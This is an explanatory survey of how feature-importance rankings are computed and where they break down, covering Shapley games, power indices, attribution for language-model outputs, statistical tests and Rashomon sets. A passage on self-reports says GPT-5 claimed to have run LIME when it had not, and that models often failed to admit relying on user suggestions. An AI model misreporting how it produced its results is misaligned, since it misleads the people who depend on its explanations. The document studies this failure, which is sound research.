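|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign location | 3 | 0.31 | ½ |
| New device | 3 | 0.31 | ½ |
| Amount | 4 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Night-time | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |

The amount still gets some credit in the similarity game, because a high amount makes an alert more likely while location or device is unknown, but it gets none in the sufficiency game. Létoffé and colleagues prove that a feature scores 0 in the sufficiency game exactly when it is irrelevant. Adding a feature can't break a guarantee, so contributions are never negative and can't cancel out. A relevant feature completes at least one sufficient set, so its average contribution is positive.

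The similarity game is easier to use in practice, since it only requires running the SHAP program on a model that returns 1 when the decision is unchanged and 0 otherwise. On six small decision trees with several classes, the original program ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one on 4 to 15 instances per tree, and the modified version never did. But the change can't correct the ranking for the four-feature classifier, because it only reverses the sign of every score there, and x₁ still ranks first by absolute value.

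The sufficiency game does repair it, but its scores are harder to compute. For some logical circuits, there are fast algorithms for ordinary Shapley values, but computing the sufficiency scores is NP-hard, so a fast general algorithm is unlikely to exist. Huang and Marques-Silva anticipated this in 2023. A score that is 0 exactly for irrelevant features reveals which features are relevant, and determining relevance is already hard for these circuits.

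### Power indices

The sufficiency game resembles a vote in which a group of features either wins or loses. In 1954, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik studied such games and based a committee member's power on the chance of being critical, meaning that a winning group would lose without that member. Létoffé, Huang and colleagues (2024) adapt this measure and several later power indices to features in *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores*.

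For the flagged payment, the indices all give location and device equal scores and give the other two features 0. The indices differ if the bank lowers its threshold to 3.5, which makes {location, device} and {amount} the minimal sufficient sets. Night-time scores 0 under every index in the table.

| Index | What a feature's score measures | Location and device (each) | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
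| Shapley–Shubik | Share of orders in which it completes a sufficient set | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Banzhaf | Share of sets of other features that it makes sufficient | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Deegan–Packel | Its equal share of each minimal sufficient set, averaged over those sets | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Holler–Packel | Share of minimal sufficient sets that contain it | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Responsibility index | 1 divided by the size of its smallest minimal sufficient set | 1/2 | 1 |

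Holler–Packel is the only index here that doesn't rank the amount first, because it ignores the size of the sets. Létoffé and colleagues give a more extreme example, with the minimal sufficient sets {1}, {2, 3, 4, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 4, 5, 7}. Holler–Packel ranks features 2 to 5 above feature 1, even though feature 1 alone guarantees the decision. The responsibility index has the opposite weakness, because it considers only the size of a feature's smallest set. It can therefore rank a feature in a single pair above one in many sets of three.

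*Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a guide to power indices, finds no single best index. It agrees that misleading Shapley values can result from how the game is defined, and recommends defining the game to match the question before choosing an index. It then compares indices by the principles they satisfy. For example, Banzhaf scores, unlike Shapley values, don't generally sum to the total. A Shapley value, however, can have a different sign from the effect of removing the feature from the full input. Only the leave-one-out score always has the same sign, because it is that effect.

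However, leave-one-out scores can fail to identify any contributing feature. With the threshold at 3.5, removing any one feature of the flagged payment leaves the alert in place, so all four features score 0. Naudot and colleagues prove that Shapley and Banzhaf values can't all be 0 if adding a feature never lowers v and v is nonzero for at least one set. The sufficiency game meets these conditions, but games based on a model's output often don't.

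The guide also covers the Owen value, which divides credit between groups of features and then within each group. For a fraud model, it groups location mismatch, foreign IP address and VPN use as signs of a suspicious login. If location and device form a group in the 3.5-point example, the group and the amount each get ½, and location and device get ¼ each. Treating the pair as a single feature would lose these separate scores. The guide recommends asking what would change under a different index and, if the top feature changes, finding out why.

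### Degrees of responsibility

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern introduced the degree of responsibility in 2004 as part of a theory of causes. A feature's responsibility for a decision is

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes after which the decision still stands but depends on that feature. If no such changes exist, the responsibility is 0. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, each winning vote has a responsibility of 1, because changing it would change the result. If the vote is 11 to 0, five other votes must change first, so each has a responsibility of 1/6.

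Suppose changing a feature of the flagged payment means setting it to 0. With the usual threshold of 5.5, location and device each have a responsibility of 1, and the other features have 0. With a threshold of 3.5, the alert depends on location only after the amount has changed, and on the amount only after location or device has changed. Location, device and amount therefore all have a responsibility of ½. The responsibility index instead ranks the amount first. It uses the size of the smallest set that guarantees the decision, while the degree of responsibility uses the size of the smallest set that overturns it.

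*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes ReX, a tool that applies this idea to pixels. Each pixel is either visible or masked, and the outcome is whether the classifier still returns the original class. Computing exact responsibilities for every pixel would take too long, so ReX starts with a few large regions. It masks different combinations of them, calculates each region's responsibility, and divides the responsible regions into smaller ones. It repeats this from several random divisions of the image and combines the results into a map that ranks the pixels. It then reveals pixels from the top of the ranking down until the classifier returns the original class.

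The resulting set is sufficient in a weaker sense than an abductive explanation, because it preserves the class when a chosen masking value replaces the other pixels, but not necessarily when they take other values. The set may also not be minimal. Masking pixels separately requires assuming that they don't cause each other's values, which Chockler and colleagues defend by noting that covering part of a photograph doesn't change the rest. But neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so a masked image may look unlike any that the classifier was trained on.

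ReX was tested on three standard image collections and on photographs partly covered by patches of colour. Its explanations took up 3–5% of the image on average, less than those of any other tool that used only the model's outputs. For a picture of a ladybird, less than 1% was enough. ReX was about as fast as the most efficient of these tools, and its explanations overlapped less with the background and the coloured patches. It also did better on insertion tests, partly because of how it selects pixels, as with LiMA. The small sets show how little of an image the classifier needs, but they don't show that ReX ranks the pixels within them correctly.

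### Learned selection

Other methods train a neural network to choose the features. L2X (Learning to Explain), which Jianbo Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains two networks together. A selector takes the whole instance and picks k features, and a predictor uses only those features to approximate the model's output. This training approximately maximises the mutual information between the selected features and the output, which measures how much the features reveal about the output. INVASE, which Jinsung Yoon and colleagues introduced in 2019, penalises each selected feature instead of fixing k, so the number of features can vary between instances.

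These methods replace the logical guarantee with a statistical one, since the selected features only have to predict the output well on typical data. For the bank's alerts, location is enough for k = 1 because device always has the same value. For k = 2, location and night-time predict the alert as well as location and device do, so the choice of second feature is arbitrary.

The selected set is also unordered. Sorting its features by the selector's internal scores would not necessarily rank them by contribution, because training rewards the set as a whole.

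A more serious problem is that the selector can encode the decision in its choice of features. Suppose that k = 1 and the selector picks night-time whenever the alert fires and the amount whenever it doesn't. The predictor can learn to predict an alert whenever night-time is the selected feature, and it will then be right every time. Yet night-time is equally common among alerts and other payments in the bank's data, so its value gives no information about the decision.

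Neil Jethani and colleagues described this problem in 2021 and proposed training the predictor separately, on randomly chosen sets of features, so that it can't learn the selector's code. Given only night-time, the predictor would give an alert a probability of 1%, the rate for all payments, so the selector would have to pick location or device to get a better prediction.

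## What is being ranked when a model writes text

Every method so far has explained a single output, such as the fraud score of 11 or the decision to raise an alert. A language model instead writes its answer one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. For a prompt x and an answer of T tokens,

p(y₁, …, y_T | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

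When a model writes text, the first token it generates is an output and then becomes part of the input for later tokens, so "which words mattered?" can mean several things. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) notes that this makes methods such as LIME and SHAP harder to apply to generated text than to a classifier's label.

### Three questions about one translation

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". One can ask at least three questions about it:

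- Which of the words available to the model helped it predict "noir"? Both the prompt and the model's own "Le chien est" can receive credit, and in Nguyen's illustration most of it goes to the model's own words.
- Given that the model had already written "Le chien est", which words of the prompt explain "noir"? The credit now goes mainly to "black".
- Which words of the prompt explain the whole answer? The score is now the sum of the log-probabilities of all the answer's tokens, so "dog" should also matter because of "chien".

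The instruction to translate into French probably matters a lot for the first word, "Le". By the time the model reaches "noir", the words it has already written show that the sentence is in French, so the instruction may matter much less. The same prompt word could therefore rank near the top for one word of the answer and near the bottom for another.

### The five choices

Nguyen proposes that every ranking for generated text come with an "attribution contract" that states five choices. The table shows these choices for the second question.

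| Choice | What the analyst decides | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Which number to explain | Log-probability of "noir" |
| Conditioning | What to hold fixed | "Le chien est" |
| Output | Which part of the answer to explain | "noir" |
| Process | How the model generates text | One token at a time, left to right |
| Eligible features | What can receive credit | The words of the prompt |

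The model still processes words that are held fixed, but the attribution method doesn't vary them, so it assigns them no credit.

How a model generates text matters because some language models don't write from left to right. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several rounds, so there is no fixed "next token". If such a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", one can ask which words of the prompt mattered and which round determined the answer.

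Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for treating an answer to the first question as an answer to the second. Suppose a model's summary of a document contains an invented fact, and an attribution method attributes it mostly to the summary's preceding words. Those words may rank highest only because they help predict the next one, so an engineer could be wrong to conclude that the document played no part and to change how the model generates text. To find out whether a passage in the document led to the error, the engineer has to hold the summary's earlier words fixed and rank only the words of the document.

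The second question has a drawback too, because holding the earlier words fixed leaves out indirect influence. The adjective is "noir" and not "noire" because "chien" is masculine, and the model wrote "chien" because of "dog". *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes a method, CAGE, that includes this influence. CAGE scores the influence of all earlier tokens on each generated token, then passes the credit of generated tokens back to the prompt. In a simplified version, if "chien" received 60% of the credit for "noir" and "black" received 40%, and "dog" received all the credit for "chien", then "dog" would get 60% of the credit for "noir" and rank above "black".

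### How far the order moves

Nguyen measured the effect of these choices on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open language model. The model answered 120 questions from Natural Questions Open, a public question-answering data set, in up to 16 tokens each. Nguyen then used integrated gradients, with an all-zero reference, to explain each generated token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

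When every earlier token could receive credit, the tokens the model had already written got 29% of the total absolute attribution and the question got 25%. The system prompt, which contains general instructions, got 10%. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens, especially the one that marks the start of the text and has no content. These shares come from short answers and might differ for long ones.

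Nguyen then changed one choice at a time and compared the two rankings of the prompt's tokens.

| Change | Spearman's ρ | Top-5 overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the model's own tokens fixed | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Explaining the log-probability instead of the logit | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Explaining the probability instead of the logit | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Explaining the probability instead of the log-probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

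Holding the model's own tokens fixed removes them from the list and replaces nearly half of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens.

The last row is surprising because a probability and its logarithm always rise and fall together. Their slopes also rank the features identically at any single point, since the slope of the probability is the slope of the log-probability times the probability. Integrated gradients can still rank the features differently for the two, because it averages slopes along a path, and explaining the probability gives more weight to the parts of the path where the token is already likely.

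### When the route through the model changes

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so in each expert layer a router sends every token to a few of many small networks, called experts. As integrated gradients moves the input from the reference to its real value, the router can switch experts, which makes the output jump.

Suppose the output rises steadily by 2 along the path and also jumps by 3 when the router switches. The total change is 5, but integrated gradients only adds up slopes, so the scores sum to 2. Completeness fails because no feature gets credit for the jump.

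Nguyen tested this on 60 of the questions by measuring the gap between the summed scores and the actual change in output, as a percentage of that change. When the router chose experts again at each point on the path, the median gap was 56% with 20 points, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When Nguyen made the router keep the experts it had chosen for the real input, the gap was 37% with 50 points and 17% with 200. Switching experts therefore caused much but not all of the gap. Errors of this size may explain some of the ranking changes in the table above.

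The gap for Steerling-8B, a masked diffusion model, shrank from 26% with 128 points to 18% with 256. Nguyen attributes this to the model's fixed choices about which blanks to fill first, though the two models also differ in many other ways.

Despite large gaps, OLMoE's rankings beat random orders for 91% of the generated tokens on a deletion test and 78% on an insertion test. The size of the gap was a weak predictor of how well a ranking would do.

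### Averaging out one token

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, propose a score that uses only the model's own probabilities. For a prompt token w, the rest of the prompt c and the answer r, it is

A(w) = log [ p(r | w, c) / p(r | c) ].

The numerator is the probability of the answer given the full prompt. The denominator is its probability when token w is unknown, which is an average over every token w′ in the model's vocabulary:

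p(r | c) = Σ p(r | w′, c) · p(w′ | c).

The model reads from left to right, but c includes words after the gap, so the model doesn't output p(w′ | c) directly. We can compute it with Bayes' rule by multiplying the probability of w′ given the words before it by the probability of the words after it given w′, then rescaling the results to sum to 1.

This is conditional replacement applied to text, so it also ranks redundant features low. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.8 with the actual token and 0.2 with the only plausible alternative. If the rest of the prompt makes the two equally likely, the denominator is 0.5 and the score is log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. If the rest of the prompt makes the actual token 99% likely, the denominator is 0.794 and the score is less than 0.01. More generally, the score can't exceed −log p(w | c), so a token that is easy to predict from the rest of the prompt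 always ranks low, however much the model relies on it.

A negative score means other tokens in that position would, on average, have made the answer more likely. In one prompt, a passage about the Cassini space probe began with the word "Passage", which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct reads as two tokens. The second, "age", had a negative score, and the model's answer was garbled. The researchers found that the model preferred a token from "Sentence", and when they replaced "Passage" with "Sentence", the answer was more coherent.

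The method has no settings to tune, unlike LIME, which has a kernel width. It performed better than or close to five other methods in most tests, but the tests covered only seven prompts and models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. It is slow because it tries the whole vocabulary at every position.

### Tokens, sentences and passages

The Cassini example also shows that tokens can be awkward units. In another prompt, Shilpika and colleagues found that the word "Sentence" scored lower in GPT-Neo, which splits it into two tokens, than in models that keep it whole. A word's rank can thus depend on how the model divides it.

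Token scores can be added or averaged to score longer units such as sentences, and the choice can change the ranking. Suppose one sentence has 20 tokens that score 0.1 each and another has 3 tokens that score 0.5 each. Adding the scores puts the long sentence first, 2 to 1.5, while averaging them puts the short one first.

Scoring the larger units directly can give yet another order. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) studied three language models that decided whether two database records described the same thing. They ranked the records' fields in two ways, by scoring whole fields and by averaging the scores of the words in each field. When the scores came from CERTA, a method that changes parts of a record and checks whether the decision changes, Kendall's τ between the two rankings averaged only 0.15 to 0.35, depending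 on the model.

Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, score sentences from the start. Their method, ESCI, is for models that return only text, without probabilities or access to their internals. It trains two networks:

1. A surrogate learns from the model's past prompts and answers. It gives a low number, called energy, to sentences that belong together and a higher one to mismatched sentences.
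2. An interpreter learns to select the prompt sentences that have low energy with a chosen sentence of the answer, while leaving behind sentences that have high energy with it. A penalty keeps the selection small.

After training, ESCI's interpreter scores a new prompt without querying the language model again. Training took 20,000 queries, while a version of LIME for sentences needed 1,000 for each prompt, so ESCI uses fewer queries in total when there are more than 20 prompts.

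To test the selections, the researchers had models write short biographies from lists of facts. They ran each model once with only the selected facts and once with only the others, and measured how much better the first text supported the original sentence. LIME scored slightly higher than ESCI on both models, with 0.131 against 0.108 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.250 against 0.228 on Gemma-2-9B. ESCI's main advantage is therefore that it needs less computation. Its surrogate also learns which sentences tend to occur together, which differs from learning what would happen if one were removed.

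For a system that looks up documents before answering, the natural unit to rank may be a whole passage. *ContextCite* (2024) defines the task for this case so that only parts of the supplied context can receive credit, and the target can be the whole response or one statement in it. Larger units make the list shorter, but they can still be redundant, like the two values in "1 OR 1". For example, two passages may give the same date.

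### Asking the model for its own ranking

Asking the model which inputs mattered takes the least work of any ranking method. Teofili and colleagues used three styles of prompt to have Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B score the features of each pair of records. Kendall's τ between the rankings from different prompts was often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama, and averaged about 0.6 for GPT-5.

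The models' own rankings also did worse when the researchers removed features from the top down and tracked decision accuracy. The area under the accuracy curve, which is smaller for better rankings, was 0.15 to 0.32 for self-reported rankings of fields and below 0.1 for measured ones. When asked how it had calculated its scores, GPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME, but in several cases it called the numbers "illustrative placeholders".

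Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested only which feature ranked first. Models chose between two options, such as two drugs, that each had four attributes rated low, medium or high, and then named the attribute that mattered most. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to each model's earlier choices and used it to infer the most important attribute in new choices. The regression predicted 80.4% of the new choices, but the attribute it ranked first matched the one the model named only 61.0% of the time.

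That comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. When the regression mispredicts a model's choice, its top attribute supports an option the model rejected, so a model that names a reason for its actual choice can't match it. Without those cases, the agreement is about 76%. The models also almost never named an irrelevant attribute such as the symmetry of the packaging, so their answers weren't arbitrary.

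*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) found that self-reports did worse on a simpler question. Eleven frontier models answered questions that came with a user's suggested answer, and reported what their answers had relied on. A suggestion counted as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it, but at most once in four attempts without it. It counted as non-influential if the model gave a different answer despite it, or gave the suggested answer in at least three of the four attempts without it. Each model's score was the average of its accuracy on influential and non-influential suggestions, so guessing would earn 0.50. The scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.66. Nine models acknowledged at most 31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71%, but also credited 65% of non-influential ones.

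Training can improve this a lot. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned four smaller open models on their own answers, after correcting the final statement to match the removal test results. Their scores rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. When the prompt contained two conflicting sources, the three models tested scored only 0.75–0.79 without extra training. The statements give only a yes or no for each source, so they don't show whether the models could rank several influential sources. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) instead trains models to name the word that an attribution method ranks first, which ties the models' reports to that method's choices.

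Some researchers use one model to grade rankings for another. In *DMDINTEL*, Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026) asked GPT-4.1 to rank the words that mattered for a text's label, then used its lists as the correct answers when grading rankings for three other models. GPT-4.1's lists matched human annotators' lists fairly well. But this tests whether a ranking looks sensible to a reader, and the three models may have relied on different words.

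Self-reports are more useful as a first guess. Teofili and colleagues' method, Ellmer, prompts a model for its top features in three ways, keeps the features that appear most often in the answers, and runs removal tests only on those. The resulting rankings were about as good as those from full testing and took far fewer tokens to produce.

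## Noise, ties and equally good models

Sorting scores always produces an order, even when the scores are too uncertain to support one. A method that uses random sampling can give different scores each time it runs on the same model. Even an exact method may rank the features differently for another model that predicts equally well.

### Sampling error in a fixed model

With a zero reference, the amount adds 4 points to the flagged payment's score in every feature order. Location adds 6 points in half of the orders and none in the rest, so its Shapley value is 3. Suppose a program estimates location's value from four random orders. If location adds 6 points in three or four of them, the estimate is 4.5 or 6, and the program wrongly ranks location above the amount. It makes this mistake in 5 out of 16 runs with four orders, and in about 2% of runs with 35.

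Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, prove a simple condition under which one run gets the order right. Write μ for a feature's average score over many runs and σ² for the variance between runs. If the scores of features i and j are independent, μᵢ is larger than μⱼ, and

σᵢ² + σⱼ² ≤ ε(μᵢ − μⱼ)²,

then a single run ranks i above j with a probability of at least 1 − ε. Because the gap is squared, features half as far apart need four times as many samples. The condition assumes nothing about the shape of the distributions, so it is cautious. For location and the amount with 35 orders, it only guarantees an error rate below 26%. For a top-k set, the possible errors add up over every pair with one feature inside the set and one outside, which makes 75 pairs for the top 5 of 20 features.

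### Testing the top ranks

In practice, the true averages are unknown, so Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test the order using the samples. They first test whether any other feature's true score could be at least as high as that of the feature with the highest estimated score. The p-value accounts for this feature having been chosen because it came first. If the test rules out every other feature, they compare the second feature with those below it, and continue down the ranking until a comparison fails. A separate test for the top-k set compares each member with each feature outside the set and ignores the order within it.

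The procedure guarantees a probability of at least 1 − α that all the ranks it verifies are correct, where the user chooses α. The guarantee requires scores that are independent, unbiased and normally distributed, with known variances. Shapley sampling nearly meets these conditions when it draws many samples separately for each feature.

When the runner-up is the closest rival, the test for first place reduces to

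(φ̂₁ − φ̂₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂) > z,

where φ̂ is an estimated score, s² is the variance of a single sampled contribution, n is the number of samples, and z is 1.96 for α = 0.05. With equal sample sizes, each feature needs about

n = z²(s₁² + s₂²) / (φ̂₁ − φ̂₂)².

For the amount, s² is 0, and for location it is 9. The gap is 1, so n is about 35. Location and device have equal true scores, so no number of samples can establish an order.

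Repeating a test with more samples until it succeeds can push the error rate above α, because each repeat is another opportunity to get a significant result by chance. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two algorithms that avoid this. When a comparison fails, StableSHAP estimates how many samples it needs, discards the old samples for both features and draws new ones. SPRT-SHAP keeps all its samples and uses a sequential test, which requires stronger evidence but lets the user check at any time.

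The experiments tested both algorithms on neural networks for five tabular data sets, with 30 inputs from each and 50 runs per input, and treated the most common ranking as correct. When an algorithm reached a conclusion within its sample budget, the error rate was at most α, even on the worst input. StableSHAP's worst error rates equalled this limit, at 10% for α = 0.1 and 20% for α = 0.2. SPRT-SHAP's never exceeded 8%, but at α = 0.1 it failed to verify the order of the top five features on any of the data sets.

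Ordinary Shapley estimates often fail these tests. On German credit data with 20 features, Goldwasser and Hooker couldn't verify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs at α = 0.05. In the best case, they verified the first six places. A ranked list of all 20 features would not show this difference.

### Separation across repeated runs

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, measure how far down the list the order survives repeated runs. They run a method many times on one instance, sort the features by average score and estimate the distribution of each feature's scores. For two features with distributions p and q, the separation is

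d(p, q) = 1 − ∫min(p, q) / ∫max(p, q),

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. A ranking is k-stable if k is the largest number for which every two of the top k features have a separation of at least 0.9. For normal distributions with equal spread, this means that the averages are about 2.7 standard deviations apart. A single run would then swap the two features about 3% of the time.

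The definition has a gap, because it doesn't compare the last of the k features with the next one down. Suppose there are enough samples to separate the amount (4 points) from location and device (3 points each). Whichever of those two comes second is well separated from the amount, so the ranking is 2-stable even though chance decides which one it is. The paper's version for groups avoids this by requiring every feature in the group to be well separated from every feature outside it. The amount passes by itself, and so does the group of amount, location and device, but the amount and location don't pass as a pair. On customer-churn data, LIME's top six features passed this test for about 60% of instances, and its top four for only about 30%.

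The main experiment used 50 instances from each of four data sets and ran each method 50 times per instance. LIME and SHAP used the same number of samples and the same background data. The table shows results for a random forest, giving how often each method's k was at least as high as the other's. Ties count for both methods, so a row can sum to more than 100%.

| Data set | SHAP at least as stable | LIME at least as stable |
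|---|---|---|
| Customer churn | 100% | 0% |
| Diabetes | 100% | 0% |
| Heart disease | 74% | 36% |
| Phone prices | 96% | 16% |

SHAP also did better with the three other types of model. On the churn and diabetes data, its scores barely changed between runs, so even tiny gaps between features counted as full separation.

A high k is not evidence that a ranking is right. As Conti and colleagues note, a method that ignored the model and always returned the same arbitrary numbers would be perfectly stable. LIME can have a milder form of this problem. With enough samples, a narrow kernel and a wide kernel would each produce a stable ranking for the fraud alert, but the two rankings would have different features at the top.

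### Intervals and tiers

Repeated runs also can't show how uncertain the model's own predictions are. In a classification tree, each leaf predicts the share of its training cases that belong to a class. If 20 of a leaf's 60 cases are positive, it predicts 1/3. One more case could change the prediction to 20/61 or 21/61, depending on its class, and the change would be larger in a leaf with fewer cases.

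Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues use this idea in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) to give each Shapley value a range. The user chooses a number of extra cases, and the method finds the lowest and highest Shapley value each feature could get across all the ways of distributing those cases among the leaves. The tree's splits stay fixed, so each Shapley value is a weighted sum of the leaf predictions, and the method can find these limits without retraining.

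In one example, a decision tree classified a patient as not having diabetes. The table shows the three highest-ranked features with two extra cases.

| Feature | Shapley value | Range of absolute value |
|---|---|---|
| Blood glucose | −0.137 | 0.133 to 0.141 |
| Body mass index | −0.130 | 0.122 to 0.135 |
| Age | −0.059 | 0.053 to 0.073 |

The ranges for glucose and body mass index overlap, but both lie well above the range for age, so glucose and body mass index share the top tier and age ranks below them. If the method averages over the possible distributions of extra cases instead of using the worst one, the top two ranges no longer overlap and glucose comes first.

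Two features' score ranges can overlap even when one feature always ranks above the other. Suppose one feature scores 0.5w and another 0.4w, where w is the prediction of a leaf and lies between 0.6 and 0.8. Their ranges are 0.30 to 0.40 and 0.24 to 0.32, but the first feature scores higher for every value of w. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend computing a range for the difference between the two scores, though in their experiments they compare the separate ranges, which is simpler.

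They also retrained models on 100 resampled versions of the training data and checked whether the features with the widest ranges were the ones whose scores varied most. The average rank correlation was 0.80 to 0.92 for random forests and 0.36 to 0.57 for single trees. The correlation may be lower for single trees because the method keeps the splits fixed, while retraining can change a single tree's splits completely. Even a high correlation shows only that the method identifies the most variable features, not that its ranges are wide enough.

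### Equally good models

Many different models can fit the same data about equally well. The Rashomon set contains all the models of a given type whose error on the data is at most some tolerance ε:

R(ε) = {f : L(f) ≤ ε},

where L(f) is the model's average loss. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

Laberge and colleagues use a toy problem to show how models in this set can disagree about a single prediction. They generated 1,000 points with four features and the outcome

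y = −8·cos(x₁ − x₂)·cos(x₁ + x₂) + 1.5·x₃ + noise.

Swapping x₁ and x₂ changes neither the formula nor the distribution of the data, in which the two have a correlation of 0.75. The formula does not use the fourth feature. Five neural networks trained on this data had test errors between 0.47 and 0.62, while the outcome had a standard deviation of 4.91, so there was little reason to prefer any one network. The researchers then explained the prediction at a point where all four features equal π/2.

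Four networks ranked x₂ first. The fifth, which had the second-lowest error, ranked x₁ first. One existing way to combine such explanations is to average the models and explain the result, which gives these scores:

| Feature | Score for averaged model | Variance across networks |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ | 4.65 | 0.46 |
| x₁ | 3.90 | 0.34 |
| x₃ | 2.23 | 0.10 |
| x₄ | −0.15 | 0.12 |

The averaged ranking puts x₂ above x₁, although the two features are symmetric and have the same value at this point. The averaged model's error was 0.42, lower than that of any of the five networks, so good predictions don't prevent an unwarranted order. Averaging the ranks instead of the models gives the same order and a consensus score of 0.87 out of 1 for both features, which makes the order look well supported.

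### Keeping only the shared comparisons

Laberge and colleagues propose ranking one feature above another only if every model in the Rashomon set agrees. In the toy problem, x₁ and x₂ both rank above x₃, but neither ranks above the other. The researchers leave x₄ out of the ranking because the networks disagree about the sign of its score.

Requiring unanimity also keeps the comparisons consistent. If every model ranks A above B and B above C, every model ranks A above C. A majority vote can't guarantee this. If three models rank the features ABC, BCA and CAB, majorities put A above B, B above C and C above A. Unanimity is also cautious, since any comparison that every model agrees on appears in the averaged rankings of models from the set.

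The fraud data has an extreme version of this problem. Location and device are always equal there, so the model f has exactly the same error as g, which uses only location for the 6-point term, and as g′, which uses only device. With a zero reference, their Shapley values for the flagged payment are:

| Feature | f | g | g′ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign location | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| New device | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
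| Amount | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Night-time | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The amount ranks above night-time in all three models, but no other comparison between two features comes out the same in all three. If location and device count as one feature, that feature scores 6 in every model, and the whole order is the same in all three. This is not visible in the averaged scores, which give location and device 3 points each and put the amount first, although g and g′ each put another feature first.

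With real data, the Rashomon set is usually too large to list, but Laberge and colleagues found efficient ways to check for agreement across the set in additive regression, kernel ridge regression and random forests. They applied the additive regression method to house prices, allowing $200 of extra error. For the cheapest house, which sold for $52,000, predictions across the set ranged from $40,000 to $83,000. In every model, the low quality of materials and the small first floor lowered the predicted price. The lack of a garage also seemed to lower it, but had the opposite effect in some good models, so the explanation excluded it.

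The result depends on the tolerance. A very small tolerance leaves almost no alternative models, while a large one admits poor models whose disagreement can rule out any comparison. Laberge and colleagues plot how many comparisons remain at each tolerance and choose a value near a bend in the curve. This is reasonable, but it leaves the user with another setting that affects the ranking.

### An impossibility theorem for collinear features

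Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that some disagreements of this kind have no perfect solution. Their theorem concerns collinear features, which are features that are strongly correlated, and three properties of a ranking:

- It is faithful to a model if it puts j above k whenever j has the higher importance in that model.
- It is stable if it is the same for every good model.
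- It is total if it ranks every pair of features. (The paper calls this "complete", but it has nothing to do with scores summing to the output difference.)

The theorem assumes that, for any two features in a collinear group, some good models rank them in opposite orders. Under this assumption, no ranking can have all three properties.

To prove this, let φⱼ(f) be the importance of feature j in model f. By assumption, there are good models f and f′ with φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f) and φₖ(f′) > φⱼ(f′). Suppose a ranking is faithful, stable and total. Because it is total, it ranks one of the two features above the other, say j above k. Because it is stable, it also ranks j above k for f′. But faithfulness to f′ requires k to rank above j, which is a contradiction.

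The argument depends mostly on the assumption, which Caraker and colleagues justify by symmetry. If swapping j and k leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, as in the toy problem, then any good model that gives the two features unequal importance has a counterpart with those two inputs swapped. The counterpart has the same expected loss, but the importance of the two features is reversed.

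Correlated features needn't be symmetric, though. If one predicts the outcome much better than the other, all good models may rank them in the same order. In one of the paper's credit examples, 28% of the stated reasons for refusing a loan changed between models when the correlation was 0.9, but none changed when it was 0.5 to 0.7. The theorem therefore applies to features that can replace each other with little loss of accuracy, and a high correlation alone doesn't show that two features can.

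### How common the problem is

To find out how often rankings change, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 gradient-boosted tree models, differing only in their random seeds, on each of 77 public data sets. They counted a data set as unstable if, for at least one pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5, more than two of the 20 models ranked the pair in the less common order. Of the 77 data sets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for data sets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

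The paper describes 68% as a lower bound because a test with 20 models can miss an unstable pair. But chance can also make a fairly stable pair look unstable. A pair with a true flip rate of 5% has about an 8% chance of exceeding the limit, so a data set with 30 such pairs would have about a 90% chance of counting as unstable if the pairs were independent. An unstable pair may also be far down the list, where few readers would look. The survey is good evidence that retraining often changes some part of a ranking, but it doesn't show that the top feature changes in 68% of data sets.

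### Averaging and reporting ties

Caraker and colleagues' remedy, called DASH, trains many models independently and averages each feature's absolute SHAP values across them. If the averages can't separate two features, DASH reports a tie instead of forcing them into an order. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, the flip rate for correlated pairs was 18.7% with single models and 3.7% with averages over 25 models. Resampling the SHAP values of a single model left the rate at 18.8%, because the disagreement came from differences between models, not from sampling error.

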